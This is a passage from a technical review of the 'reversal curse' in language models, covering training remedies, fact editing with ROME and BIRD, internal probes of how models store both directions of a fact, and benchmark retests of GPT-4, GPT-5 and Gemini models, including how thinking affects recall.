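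### Putting the text back in the prompt

All these methods try to put the reverse link in the weights. The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and retrieve the text when someone asks a question. A system that finds the right document should reverse the fact as well as Gemini 1.5 Flash did when Lampinen and colleagues put the training sentences in its prompt. The search also works equally well in both directions, because it can find "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" as easily at the end of a sentence as at the beginning.

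Jeon and colleagues regard this as a separate problem, since it draws on in-context knowledge. They add that thinking can help a model work with evidence it already has, but doesn't guarantee that it can retrieve a fact from its weights in reverse. The distinction matters much more for judging honesty than for getting an answer, because a right answer after a search doesn't show that the model could have given it without searching.

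Retrieval also depends on finding the right text and fitting it into the prompt. Pan and colleagues list long contexts among its weaknesses, because long contexts take more compute to process and models use them less well. They also cite earlier work in which retrieval still beat fine-tuning on paraphrases.

### What the successful changes have in common

Reversed text, blank infilling, masked fine-tuning and diffusion training all train the model to predict A from B. This fits what Coda-Forno and colleagues found about making A a prediction target, although Ma and colleagues' identity bridge can sometimes work without training the model to predict A from B. Cycle tokens and retrieval give the model a way to answer without building the backward link.

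None of these changes rewarded a model for being more forthcoming. Golovneva and colleagues did not train their models to disclose names, and Lv and colleagues raised GLM's score from 0% to 88% by changing only how it learned the facts. A missing link in the reverse direction explains both why the original models failed and why these changes helped. If the models had been withholding the names, there would be no obvious reason for blank infilling to change that.

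None of these studies reports that a leading commercial model uses its remedy. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights, and Pan and colleagues fine-tuned models with at most 8 billion, but *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled diffusion models up to 100 billion. Commercial developers could be using reversed or masked text without saying so. The size of a model's reversal gap wouldn't show whether they are, because ordinary training text that states a fact in both orders also narrows the gap.

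## How the two directions are stored inside the model

Masked training and reversed text can get a model to answer in both directions, but correct answers don't show how the model stores the fact. It might store one fact that it can use in both directions, or a separate entry for each direction. If it stores one fact, correcting "A is B" should also correct "B is A". If it stores two entries, the model should still give the old answer to the reverse question. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two cases by rewriting single facts in a model's weights and by comparing its internal states on forward and reverse questions.

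### Feed-forward layers as a memory

Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. In early work on a small model, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the feed-forward layers act as a memory. Leaving out constant terms, such a layer turns its input vector x into

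FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

Training sets the vectors kᵢ, called keys, and vᵢ, called values. The function f typically keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. When x resembles the key kᵢ, the layer adds a large amount of vᵢ to its output, and otherwise it adds little or nothing. No part of the formula takes a value and returns its key.

If the subject of a fact acts as a key that retrieves its attributes, we should expect the reversal curse. "Tom Cruise" in the text would retrieve his mother's name, but the model would need a separate stored link to get from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" to her son.

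The evidence from Geva and colleagues fits this picture only loosely. They studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer, sampled 160 keys and found the training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns in those passages and found at least one for every key. One key was activated by text ending in "substitutes", another by text about television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the next word of its key's top passage up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing but too rarely to show that the layers work as a table of facts.

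A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value that went into it. This suggests that no single cell holds the name of Tom Cruise's mother.

Later researchers still use the formula but are more careful about what it explains. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents knowledge retrieval as only "one interpretation" of these layers. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), describes recalling a fact as a complex process spread over many layers and attention heads.

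### Rewriting a single fact

The idea that the subject is the key comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model on the same prompt three times. The first run was normal, and in the second they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually made the model answer incorrectly. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run, then measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

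Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers contributed much more at this position than attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve a subject's attributes when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

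They then tested this idea by writing new facts into the weights with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats W, the second weight matrix of one feed-forward layer, as a memory that returns the value Wk for the key k. Changing the Space Needle's stored location from Seattle to Paris takes three steps.

1. The model reads short random texts that end in "Space Needle". ROME averages the activity inside the chosen layer at the last token of the name, which gives the key k\*.
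2. ROME searches for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that position. The search also penalises changes to what the model says the Space Needle is.
3. ROME changes the matrix so that the key returns the new value, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Here C measures how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and Λ is a vector chosen so that Ŵk\* = v\*. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

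The formula also shows why we shouldn't expect the edit to work in reverse. Substituting the definition of Λ gives the change in the layer's output for any other key k:

Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The fraction is 1 when k is the Space Needle's own key and close to zero when k is unrelated to it. This keeps the edit from affecting other facts. But a question about the landmarks of Paris doesn't mention the Space Needle, so it produces other keys, and the new value barely affects the result. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME edits a fact in only one direction, so changing both directions takes two edits.

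### Asking the edited model in reverse

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, measured how completely edits fail in reverse. Their benchmark, BAKE, consists of deliberately false edits. The main part has 4,694 edits across 25 relations whose reverse question has one answer. Another 3,184 edits involve relations whose reverse question has several answers, such as which books Kafka wrote, and BAKE tests these in reverse only with a yes-or-no question.

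One edit in the main part changes the model's answer to the forward prompt "Paris is the capital of" from France to England. The reverse question is what the capital of England is, and a yes-or-no version is whether that capital is Paris. The researchers kept an edit only if the unedited model answered the reverse question correctly, in this case with London.

The forward and reverse scores below count an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. The yes-or-no score is the percentage of cases in which "yes" became more probable than "no". All results are for Llama-2 with 7 billion weights.

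| Editing method | Forward | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.72 | 0.21 | 8.18 |
| MEMIT, a later relative of ROME | 99.85 | 0.14 | 30.10 |
| ROME | 99.70 | 0.26 | 40.78 |
| BIRD, the new method | 99.90 | 0.28 | 42.72 |

A model edited to say that Paris is the capital of England typically completes "Paris is the capital of" with "England", but still prefers London when asked for the capital of England. It gives the new fact in the forward direction and the old one in reverse, and these conflict because England has only one capital. A person who answered this way would seem confused or evasive. The model does so because the edit changed what it produces when given "Paris" but not what it produces when given "England".

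This test favored London, because the researchers selected edits for which the old reverse answer was already strong. The edit could therefore have created a link from England to Paris that was too weak to change the answer. To check, Ma, Gu and colleagues compared probabilities before and after editing. In Llama-2, the probability of the new reverse answer stayed the same or fell, so there is no sign of a weak link.

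KN, an older method that modifies individual feed-forward neurons, scored much higher on the reverse question, at 41.08% with the model GPT-J, but it seems to have damaged the old memory rather than stored a new fact that works in both directions. Its forward score was only 38.99%, so most of its edits failed even in the direction they were made. In Llama-2, it lowered the probability of the new answer, but its reverse score still improved because the probability of the old answer fell more.

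The yes-or-no scores are harder to interpret. A score of 40.78% may not mean that ROME creates part of a reverse link, because "Is the capital of England Paris?" contains the word "Paris" and so can activate the key that ROME edited. The model could go forward from Paris to England and match the result to the question, just as it could when Lin and colleagues gave it a list of names.

BIRD is meant to build the missing link into the edit. It uses an old observation about word vectors, that Paris minus France roughly equals London minus England. During the search for ROME's new value, BIRD pushes the model's representation of Paris plus "capital of" towards England, and England plus the inverse relation towards Paris. It also pushes the old pairs apart.

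BIRD raised Llama-2's yes-or-no score by about two points, a statistically significant gain, but left its reverse-question score almost unchanged. On Llama-1, the reverse-question score fell from 0.20% to 0.10%. The paper's conclusion calls BIRD's reverse performance "highly promising", which overstates these results. The reverse performance is probably weak because BIRD improves the value but still stores it under the key for Paris.

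The same problem arises in diffusion models, even though they use the text on both sides of a gap. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between whether the reverse answer is available in the model and whether a question can retrieve it. An edit fitted to one key can still fail when the question starts from the other end of the statement. The paper proposes building keys from both sides, which again means writing to two places.

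These results don't fully settle how a model stores facts it learned in pretraining. ROME is designed to write a fact under a single key, which partly explains why its edits don't reverse. Fine-tuning involves no preset key and fails just as badly, so the finding isn't limited to ROME, but we still need to look at models that can answer in both directions.

### Inside models that answer both ways

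Coda-Forno and colleagues did this with models that had learned to reverse through masked training. The training was either ordinary masked language modelling with two-way attention or the masked fine-tuning of Pan and colleagues, which keeps one-way attention. The table shows accuracy on reverse questions, in per cent, and what happened when the training never made the model predict A.

| Dataset | Two-way attention | Masked fine-tuning | A never a target |
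|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

The two methods aren't directly comparable on the last two datasets, because the researchers tested one with a 340-million-weight BERT model and the other with a 4-billion-weight Gemma model. The zeros are the more important result, and a further test suggests that they have little to do with reversal itself. The team trained a two-way model on "A > B" while hiding A or the relation but never B, so the model always saw B and needed it to work out A. When they then asked the *forward* question, "A > ?", the model never answered B. Apparently, a model doesn't learn to produce a name by reading it and using it to predict something else.

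Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that this might affect chat models. In many training set-ups, the loss covers only the assistant's answers, so names that appear only in the user's questions might become hard for the model to produce. They didn't test this possibility.

A model could also get reverse questions right by learning only that A and B go together and giving A whenever it sees B. To check for this, the researchers trained models on "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then prompted them with "glon are more dangerous than". A model that had learned only the association would answer "femp", which would be false. None did, so the models had learned which way round the relation goes.

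To find out whether the two directions share a single representation, the team recorded activity in the feed-forward layers just before the model gave its answer. They measured the angle between the states for a fact and its reverse, averaged over 20 facts. The angle was large with both training methods. As a baseline for the two-way model, they compared the states for the same fact with and without its answer hidden, and that angle was much smaller.

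The states for a fact and its reverse might differ in a consistent way even if they are far apart. In word vectors, for example, the difference between "man" and "king" is similar to the difference between "woman" and "queen". Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for such a pattern by subtracting the reverse state from the forward state. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish these differences from the differences between the states for two separate facts.

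With masked fine-tuning, the probe couldn't distinguish a true reversal from a step to an unrelated fact. With two-way attention, its errors were mainly between reversals and steps to other facts about the same source. The linear probe found no reusable reversal step in either model. The researchers conclude that both models probably store the two directions as separate entries, but note that a non-linear mapping could still connect them.

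The two states might also differ for reasons other than separate storage. They come from the moment when the model is about to say B in one case and A in the other, so they would have to differ somewhat even if both answers came from one stored fact. The comparison with unrelated facts is better evidence, since a shared source should make the two states at least a little closer than unrelated pairs. But the sharing could also happen earlier, where the model reads the names, and the team didn't measure there. The team also explains the stronger clustering by subject inconsistently, attributing it to masked fine-tuning in the results section and to two-way attention in the conclusion. They say that a model that passes their tests could be said to have learned the reversal in its behavior, however its memory is organized.

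### The same entity in two roles

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) focus on entities rather than facts. The binding problem is an old question in neuroscience and cognitive science about how a mind connects separate pieces of information that belong to one thing. Wang and Sun conjecture that transformers do this badly in two ways.

They call the first one "inconsistency". The name Alice can be a model's input or its output, and the model may represent her differently in each role. What it learns about Alice as a subject then might not affect its ability to give her name as an answer. The four-token model used earlier to explain next-word training is an extreme case, because the scores for what follows a1 and the scores for producing a1 are separate numbers that training can change independently.

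The second is entanglement, meaning that the representations of different concepts overlap. A training step meant to update the representation of Alice can then disturb what the model has stored about someone else, so even a consistent representation may not generalise well.

Wang and Sun report experiments that support both conjectures. Based on these results, they designed a model that uses a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts an internal representation of the missing part instead of its tokens. Alice then has the same kind of representation as an answer and as an input. Wang and Sun present this as the first model to overcome the reversal curse without specially augmented training data or masks that let it look ahead. They added no reversed copies of facts for the purpose, but a model may still need to see some facts stated in both orders to learn to reverse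 others. Adding memory layers that keep concepts apart improved the results further, which fits the idea that entanglement is part of the cause.

The larger limitation is that the model needed a lot of human help. Wang and Sun name learning to bind concepts "with less human scaffolding" as the open challenge, and ordinary web text doesn't mark which words refer to the same person. The earlier preprint, *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), also reports that a model that could reverse facts was able to combine stored facts to solve large arithmetic problems better than the leading language models of early 2025. The abstract of the published version leaves out this comparison.

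### Two entries or one poorly bound concept

Both accounts can be true of a model that shows the reversal curse. Separate entries describe how the weights store the facts, and poor binding is a reason why learning one entry doesn't produce the other. A model that doesn't connect Alice the subject with Alice the answer has to learn the reverse direction as if it were a new fact. The accounts lead to different predictions about models that have overcome the reversal curse. An edit to one direction should carry over to the other if the model overcame the curse by binding each entity properly, but not if it did so by learning a second entry.

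Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind on small models with ordinary next-token training. They invented 1,000 families of ten people and left out every "father" and "mother" fact for half the families. For example, a model might read that the son of Julian is Cory and that Julian is someone's husband, and then have to work out that Cory's father is Julian. All 27 models learned the training text perfectly. Those trained with little weight decay, the setting that keeps weights small, failed on the missing facts. With stronger weight decay, some models got nearly all of them right, while others still failed.

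The team compared a successful model with a failing one and looked for what they call a bilinear structure. In such a structure, the model represents a relation as a matrix M and scores whether the relation holds between s and o by

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs.

The two sides are equal, so a single matrix stores the fact once and can be used to recall it in both directions. Reading it in reverse only requires flipping the matrix over its diagonal. A key-value memory, by contrast, cannot retrieve the key from the value.

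In the middle layers of the successful model, a probe for this structure picked the right person more than 95% of the time, while guessing within the family would be right one-third of the time. Flipping the matrix for "husband" produced a matrix that worked for "wife". The failing model showed no such structure, and the probe's accuracy on it stayed mostly near the guessing rate.

The researchers then edited 50 facts in each model, giving a woman a new husband each time. Almost all of the edits worked in both models, but only in the model that reverses well did the facts that follow from them also change, such as who the new husband's wife is and who the children's father is. The researchers edited both models the same way, by fine-tuning the output weights of one feed-forward layer, so the difference must come from how the models stored the facts. Ma, Gu and colleagues could not show this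 with their edits to Llama-2 because they had no comparable model that reverses well.

This is the best evidence that one stored fact can serve both directions in an autoregressive model, though the task was easy. Everyone in a family shares a family name, which narrows each answer to three people. The fathers' names had also appeared in training as answers to "husband", so the model had practice producing them, which Coda-Forno and colleagues would say is necessary. Kim and colleagues leave open whether large pretrained models contain anything similar, and they doubt that a single structure covers every kind of knowledge.

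Both arrangements seem possible, and which one a model learns depends on its training. The failed edits suggest that ordinary language models store the two directions as separate entries. The distances and probes suggest the same for models repaired by masking, but this evidence is weaker because nobody has yet edited a fact in one of these models and checked whether the reverse changed too.

The best test of whether the two directions share a stored fact would be to take a model that masked training has taught to reverse and change "A > B" to "A > C", using only forward sentences. The directions share a fact if C now leads back to A and B no longer does, but not if B still leads to A. Researchers would have to try the edit at several depths, because Kim and colleagues found that edits carried over best in layers 1 to 4, although the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. An edit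 in too late a layer could miss a shared fact that the model had already used.

Binding needs a separate test. Researchers could record the model's internal state when it reads Alice as a subject, insert that state where the model would normally represent her as an answer, and check whether it still produces her name. They could also use a more flexible probe to search for the non-linear mapping that Coda-Forno and colleagues couldn't rule out. But a flexible enough probe can learn the pairs itself, so its results would be harder to trust, and only an intervention would show whether the model uses the connection.

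## Reverse questions put to deployed models

Outsiders can't edit facts in GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro because OpenAI and Google don't give them access to the models' weights. They can still ask such models about many real facts in both directions and compare the scores. Berglund and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in 2023, and Calderon and colleagues did it with 13 newer models in 2026. GPT-4 correctly answered about a third of its reverse questions, and GPT-5 about three-quarters. The increase is little evidence of progress between the models because the two tests used such different questions.

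### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of a celebrity and a parent. For each pair, they asked GPT-4 to name a child of the parent. They asked each question ten times, because the model might name a sibling of the celebrity, and counted it as answered if the celebrity came up at least once. GPT-4 answered 33% of these questions.

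A note to the paper's chart gives 28% instead, without explaining the difference. For GPT-3.5, the chart shows the average over ten answers. If the 28% is also an average, it would be lower than a figure that counts a question as correct when at least one of ten answers is right.

GPT-4 probably got 519 pairs right in both directions, since 519 is 33% of 1,573. That would leave about 1,050 that it could give in only one. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported instead that the team had found 519 facts that the model could reproduce in only one direction.

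The two figures often quoted for this result, 79% and 33%, cover different sets of facts. The 79% is GPT-4's forward score on all the parents it was asked to name, while the 33% is its reverse score on only the 1,573 pairs where it had named the parent correctly. Its forward score on those pairs is therefore 100%, so the drop is larger than the quoted figures imply.

The same selection also exaggerates the effect of order, because it keeps only facts that the model recalled in the forward direction. If the researchers had started from a list of parents, asked for their children and kept the correct answers, GPT-4 would have scored 100% at naming the child. GPT-3.5 and the Llama-1 base models were also much better at naming the parent than the child, and their results are more informative because the researchers didn't choose the pairs by those models' answers. Even this comparison isn't neutral,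 since a fact that GPT-4 knows forwards is probably one that other models know forwards too.

Reverse questions about parents are also harder for a reason unrelated to training order: a parent's name often doesn't identify one person, as a celebrity's usually does. In one of the worked examples the researchers gave the base models, Aaron Taylor-Johnson's mother is Sarah Johnson. Many women have that name, so a request to name a child of Sarah Johnson has many correct answers, but the scoring accepts only one. A model that recalled every fact equally well in both directions would still show a gap on questions like this. Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name is more distinctive, but few texts mention her.

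The prompt may also have encouraged GPT-4 to decline. It included instructions to be terse and to answer "I don't know" if the answer was unknown or not applicable. In one of its three worked examples, the question was who Kathy Pratt's mother was, and the answer was "I don't know". Neither Kathy Pratt nor most celebrities' parents have famous names, so some of the model's failures may have come from following that example. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a slightly different prompt might have raised GPT-4's accuracy.

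Privacy training could also have caused refusals, but the Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, still showed the gap. The researchers scored these models on the probability they gave the correct name instead of on a written answer, so even a small chance of naming the child counted. These models could still have scored lower because the parents are obscure. The researchers call their conclusions from this experiment tentative because they couldn't see what the models had been trained on.

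### Facts that people write in both orders

Most questions people ask a chatbot wouldn't reveal the reversal curse. A model can say who the first woman in space was, for example, because many texts mention the description before the name. Berglund and colleagues point out that both orders often occur even within one passage. A writer might say that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, then begin the next sentence with "As the first woman in space". With enough such text, a model can learn each direction separately and answer questions in both without reversing anything it learned.

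This fits what He and colleagues found with symmetric relations, where the gap between directions disappeared when both names were very common. Owain Evans, who led the study of GPT-4, gave The Decoder a similar explanation for the Tom Cruise case, saying that texts are much more likely to describe Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother than Cruise as her son.

Newer models can probably answer the question about Pfeiffer's son. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, an online course page, tells students that newer models will likely connect Pfeiffer with Cruise, and hints that the date of the study explains why. A course page is weak evidence about what models do, but the suggested reason is plausible. Since September 2023, papers, articles and forum posts about the reversal curse have repeatedly printed the question followed by the answer. A model trained on those pages has seen the fact in the order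 the question requires, so a correct answer would be no evidence that it can reverse facts in general. The same will happen with any other example that becomes famous.

A useful retest therefore needs many facts that people haven't already discussed as examples of the problem.

### The WikiProfile benchmark

Calderon and colleagues built such a test, called WikiProfile, from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the facts and wrote the questions. Filtering with web search and some checking by hand left 2,150 facts.

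One of them concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of the band Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The article mentions the band before Paterson, so the band is A and Paterson is B. Like every other fact, this one has ten tasks:

- Two tasks test encoding. One gives the article up to the words "along with bassist" and asks the model to complete the sentence. The other gives the same context but ends with a question about who the bassist was.
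- Four are free questions. Two ask for the bassist, once in wording close to the article and once in a conversational style. The other two ask for the band in the same two styles.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the free questions, each with four options.

Some reverse questions needed an extra detail to have only one answer. *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, but so did other films, so the reverse question also includes the name of the director, Paola Cortellesi. A model might then recall the film from her name without connecting it to the festival. The scores on reverse questions may therefore overstate how well models can go from B to A.

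Each model gave eight answers per task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them. (A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.) If c answers to a question q are correct and i are incorrect, the grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i).

A model passes a task if g is above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues require one pass for encoding but four for knowing, because one success in a familiar context is enough to show that the fact is stored, while a model that knows the fact should still recall it when the wording or direction changes.

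This choice makes a gap between encoding and knowing almost inevitable. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others. It would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% of them (0.9⁴), even though no task was harder than any other. Real results on related questions aren't independent, so the effect should be smaller, but the difference between the two scores still isn't a pure measure of recall failure. Comparing forward and reverse questions avoids this problem, because each direction has two questions and a model has to pass both.

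The grading formula ignores refusals, such as "I don't know", and partially correct answers. A model that declined seven times and gave the right answer once would get a perfect grade. In practice this made little difference, because together these made up less than 5% of responses. The instructions asked for only the answer, which probably discouraged models from declining. The failures in this test are therefore mostly wrong answers, rather than the kind of refusal that raised suspicion in the Tom Cruise case.

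These are the percentages of facts that some of the models encoded and knew:

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

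The last column slightly overstates what a model can do with thinking turned on, because thinking sometimes makes the model miss a question it had answered correctly with thinking off.

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded nearly all the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts, respectively, despite having encoded them. With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but did worse on all three measures, so recall doesn't improve with every release. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025 and are no longer the leading models.

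Popularity affected knowing much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it knew 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. Some of this drop could be a reversal gap, because a fact counts as known only if the model also passes the reverse questions, and text about an obscure subject is less likely to state the same fact in both orders. Calderon and colleagues report the effects of popularity and direction separately, so they don't test this explanation.

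### The size of the gap

GPT-5's scores of 82.9% forwards and 74% in reverse, given earlier, are shares of the facts it had encoded, without thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model that didn't do worse in reverse. These averages don't show how often GPT-5 gave a fact in one direction and failed in the other, but the published percentages allow a rough calculation. It encoded 95.3% of all facts, and 61.6% of all facts were both encoded and known, which is about 65% of those it encoded. The rest follows by subtraction:

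| GPT-5 without thinking | Approximate share of encoded facts |
|---|---|
| Right in both directions | 65% |
| Right only forwards | 18% |
| Right only in reverse | 9% |
| Wrong in both directions | 8% |

This is very different from the fine-tuning experiments, in which reverse accuracy was close to zero. GPT-5 recalled most facts in both directions, probably because its training text contained many of them in both orders. The extra details in some reverse questions may also have helped.

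The 9% that the model got right only in reverse is harder to explain by a simple ordering effect. If a model had seen a fact only as "A, then B", it should not find the reverse question easier. The order in Wikipedia may not be the only one the model saw, since other websites could mention B first. Some forward questions are also hard for ordinary reasons, such as asking for an exact number. Similar difficulties presumably explain some of the 18% that it got right only forwards. The model failed only the reverse question about twice as often as it failed only the forward one, so direction does seem to matter, but it doesn't explain every mismatched pair of answers.

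Selection could have affected this test much as it did the one on celebrities. The answer to both encoding tasks is B, as it is for the forward questions, so looking only at encoded facts favors the forward direction. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with all the facts and still found reverse questions substantially harder. The pattern also held when they compared answers of the same type, such as people with people and places with places.

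Forward and reverse questions drawn from Wikipedia still differ in one way that the researchers couldn't remove. The item that comes first in an article is often its subject, and the later item is a detail about that subject, so a forward question tends to go from subject to detail and a reverse question from detail to subject. Going from a detail to the right subject may be harder whatever order the training text used. Only controlled experiments, like those with invented people, can separate this difficulty from the effect of training order.

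### Choosing the answer from a list

On multiple-choice questions with four options, however, nine of the 13 models found reverse questions easier than forward ones, and the other four showed little difference. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without a two-way association should struggle with reverse questions in any format. They conclude from the multiple-choice results that the association exists in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure to recall it.

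The argument doesn't account for the answer options. The options for the reverse question about Bobby Paterson are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that can recall a band's bassist but not a bassist's band could still answer correctly, by recalling who played in each band and picking the one that included Paterson.

In terms of probabilities, let A₁ to A₄ be the bands and B be Paterson. If the four are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

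P(Aᵢ | B) = p(B | Aᵢ) / [p(B | A₁) + p(B | A₂) + p(B | A₃) + p(B | A₄)].

Every term on the right side of the formula is a forward probability, from a band to Paterson. Suppose the model assigns Paterson a probability of 60% after Love and Money and 1% after each of the other three bands. The formula then gives Love and Money a probability of 0.60/0.63, or about 95%, even if the model has no link from Paterson to the band. The model can't use this method on a free question, because the prompt doesn't list the bands to compare.

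The models answered with a single letter and no thinking, but they could still have checked all four bands. A model may retrieve facts about a name while it processes the name, as Meng and colleagues concluded from their tests of GPT-2 XL. By the time a model has processed all four options, it may have retrieved enough about each band to compare it with the question. Lin and colleagues' evidence that recall tends to start from names makes this more plausible.

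WikiProfile can't rule out this explanation, because every reverse multiple-choice question lists A as an option. Restricting the analysis to encoded facts makes the problem worse, because a fact is included only if the model has shown that it can go from A to B, which is the link it would need to check the options. None of the ten tasks tests whether a model recognises A when A isn't in the prompt.

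The options also make it hard to compare the two directions. The forward question about Love and Money offers Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. Grant and Kerr also helped form the band, so the model has to know which founder was the bassist. The reverse question mentions Friends Again, which is one of its four options, so the model can rule that band out. The prompt for generating wrong answers encouraged Gemini 2.5 Pro to take them from the same article, but it didn't require the options to be equally difficult in both directions. If wrong answers are generally easier to reject in reverse questions, that could explain why so many models did better on those questions.

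The multiple-choice scores show that models have usable information about many facts they can't produce when asked an open-ended reverse question. This supports the broader claim that such failures often aren't due to missing knowledge. But a one-way link and a weak two-way link would both produce these scores, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

Researchers could test the claim more directly with Gemma 3, whose weights are public. They could ask a reverse question without listing options and compare the probabilities of the correct name and the three wrong ones, as Lampinen and colleagues did with invented people. A test with real facts would also need facts that the training text states in only one order, since otherwise the model could have learned the reverse link separately.

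### How thinking helps

Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on forward questions and 19 points on reverse questions, to roughly 95% and 93%, which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2. The gap also narrowed in most of the other models, but not in Gemini 2.5 Flash or the Gemma 3 family.

Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made models trained to do it more consistently correct, which rules out more varied answers as the main reason thinking helps. Variety makes a model more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but it shouldn't make the model more likely to get nearly all eight right. Gemma 3 isn't trained to think, so they asked it to think step by step. That raised its chance of getting at least one answer right but made it less consistent.

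In the models trained to think, thinking also recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but didn't know without thinking. For facts they hadn't encoded, the figure was below 20%. Calderon and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has already stored.

This seems right, but it leaves open how the model reaches the answer. When thinking about the Bobby Paterson question, a model could list Scottish bands from the 1980s and recall who formed each one until it reached Love and Money. It would be writing its own multiple-choice options and checking them using forward links. This method also works only if the model has encoded the fact, so it would produce the same pattern of recovery.

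In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested what the thinking text contributes by turning thinking on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. (Zorik Gekhman and Eran Ofek worked on both studies.) They asked 2,000 factual questions, most of which needed only a single fact, and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, for k up to 100. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models and nearly doubled it in one case. Complex questions didn't benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into steps probably wasn't the main reason for the gain.

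They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the model must have used the extra computation that more tokens allow. On the harder set, more filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which accuracy declined.

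Filler never matched real thinking across the full range of k, so the content of the text matters too. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had written while thinking and removed any statement that linked the answer to the question. They then turned thinking off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of about the same length.

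In one test, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. It gave the wrong name with thinking turned off, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then gave it that list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth, and it answered correctly even with thinking off. When they replaced the list with filler text, it named the seventh king. Recalling the earlier kings seems to have helped the model recall the next one in the forward direction, much as GPT-4 could recite a Bible verse once it had the verse number.

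The experiment doesn't fully show whether the list of facts helps by providing context or by supplying candidate answers. Gekhman and colleagues removed statements that answered the question but deliberately kept other mentions of the answer, because a model may recall a name without having settled on it as the answer. The list could therefore still contain the correct name, which the model could check as it would a multiple-choice option.

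The filler results suggest that writing down candidate names isn't the whole explanation, since "Let me think." contains no names. But the study didn't separate forward questions from reverse ones, so filler may help only when the model already has a link in the right direction. Running WikiProfile's reverse questions with filler would help to settle this. If filler closed most of the gap, the models must be able to get from B to A without writing down candidates. If only real thinking closed it, the models would more likely be writing down names and checking each one in the forward direction.

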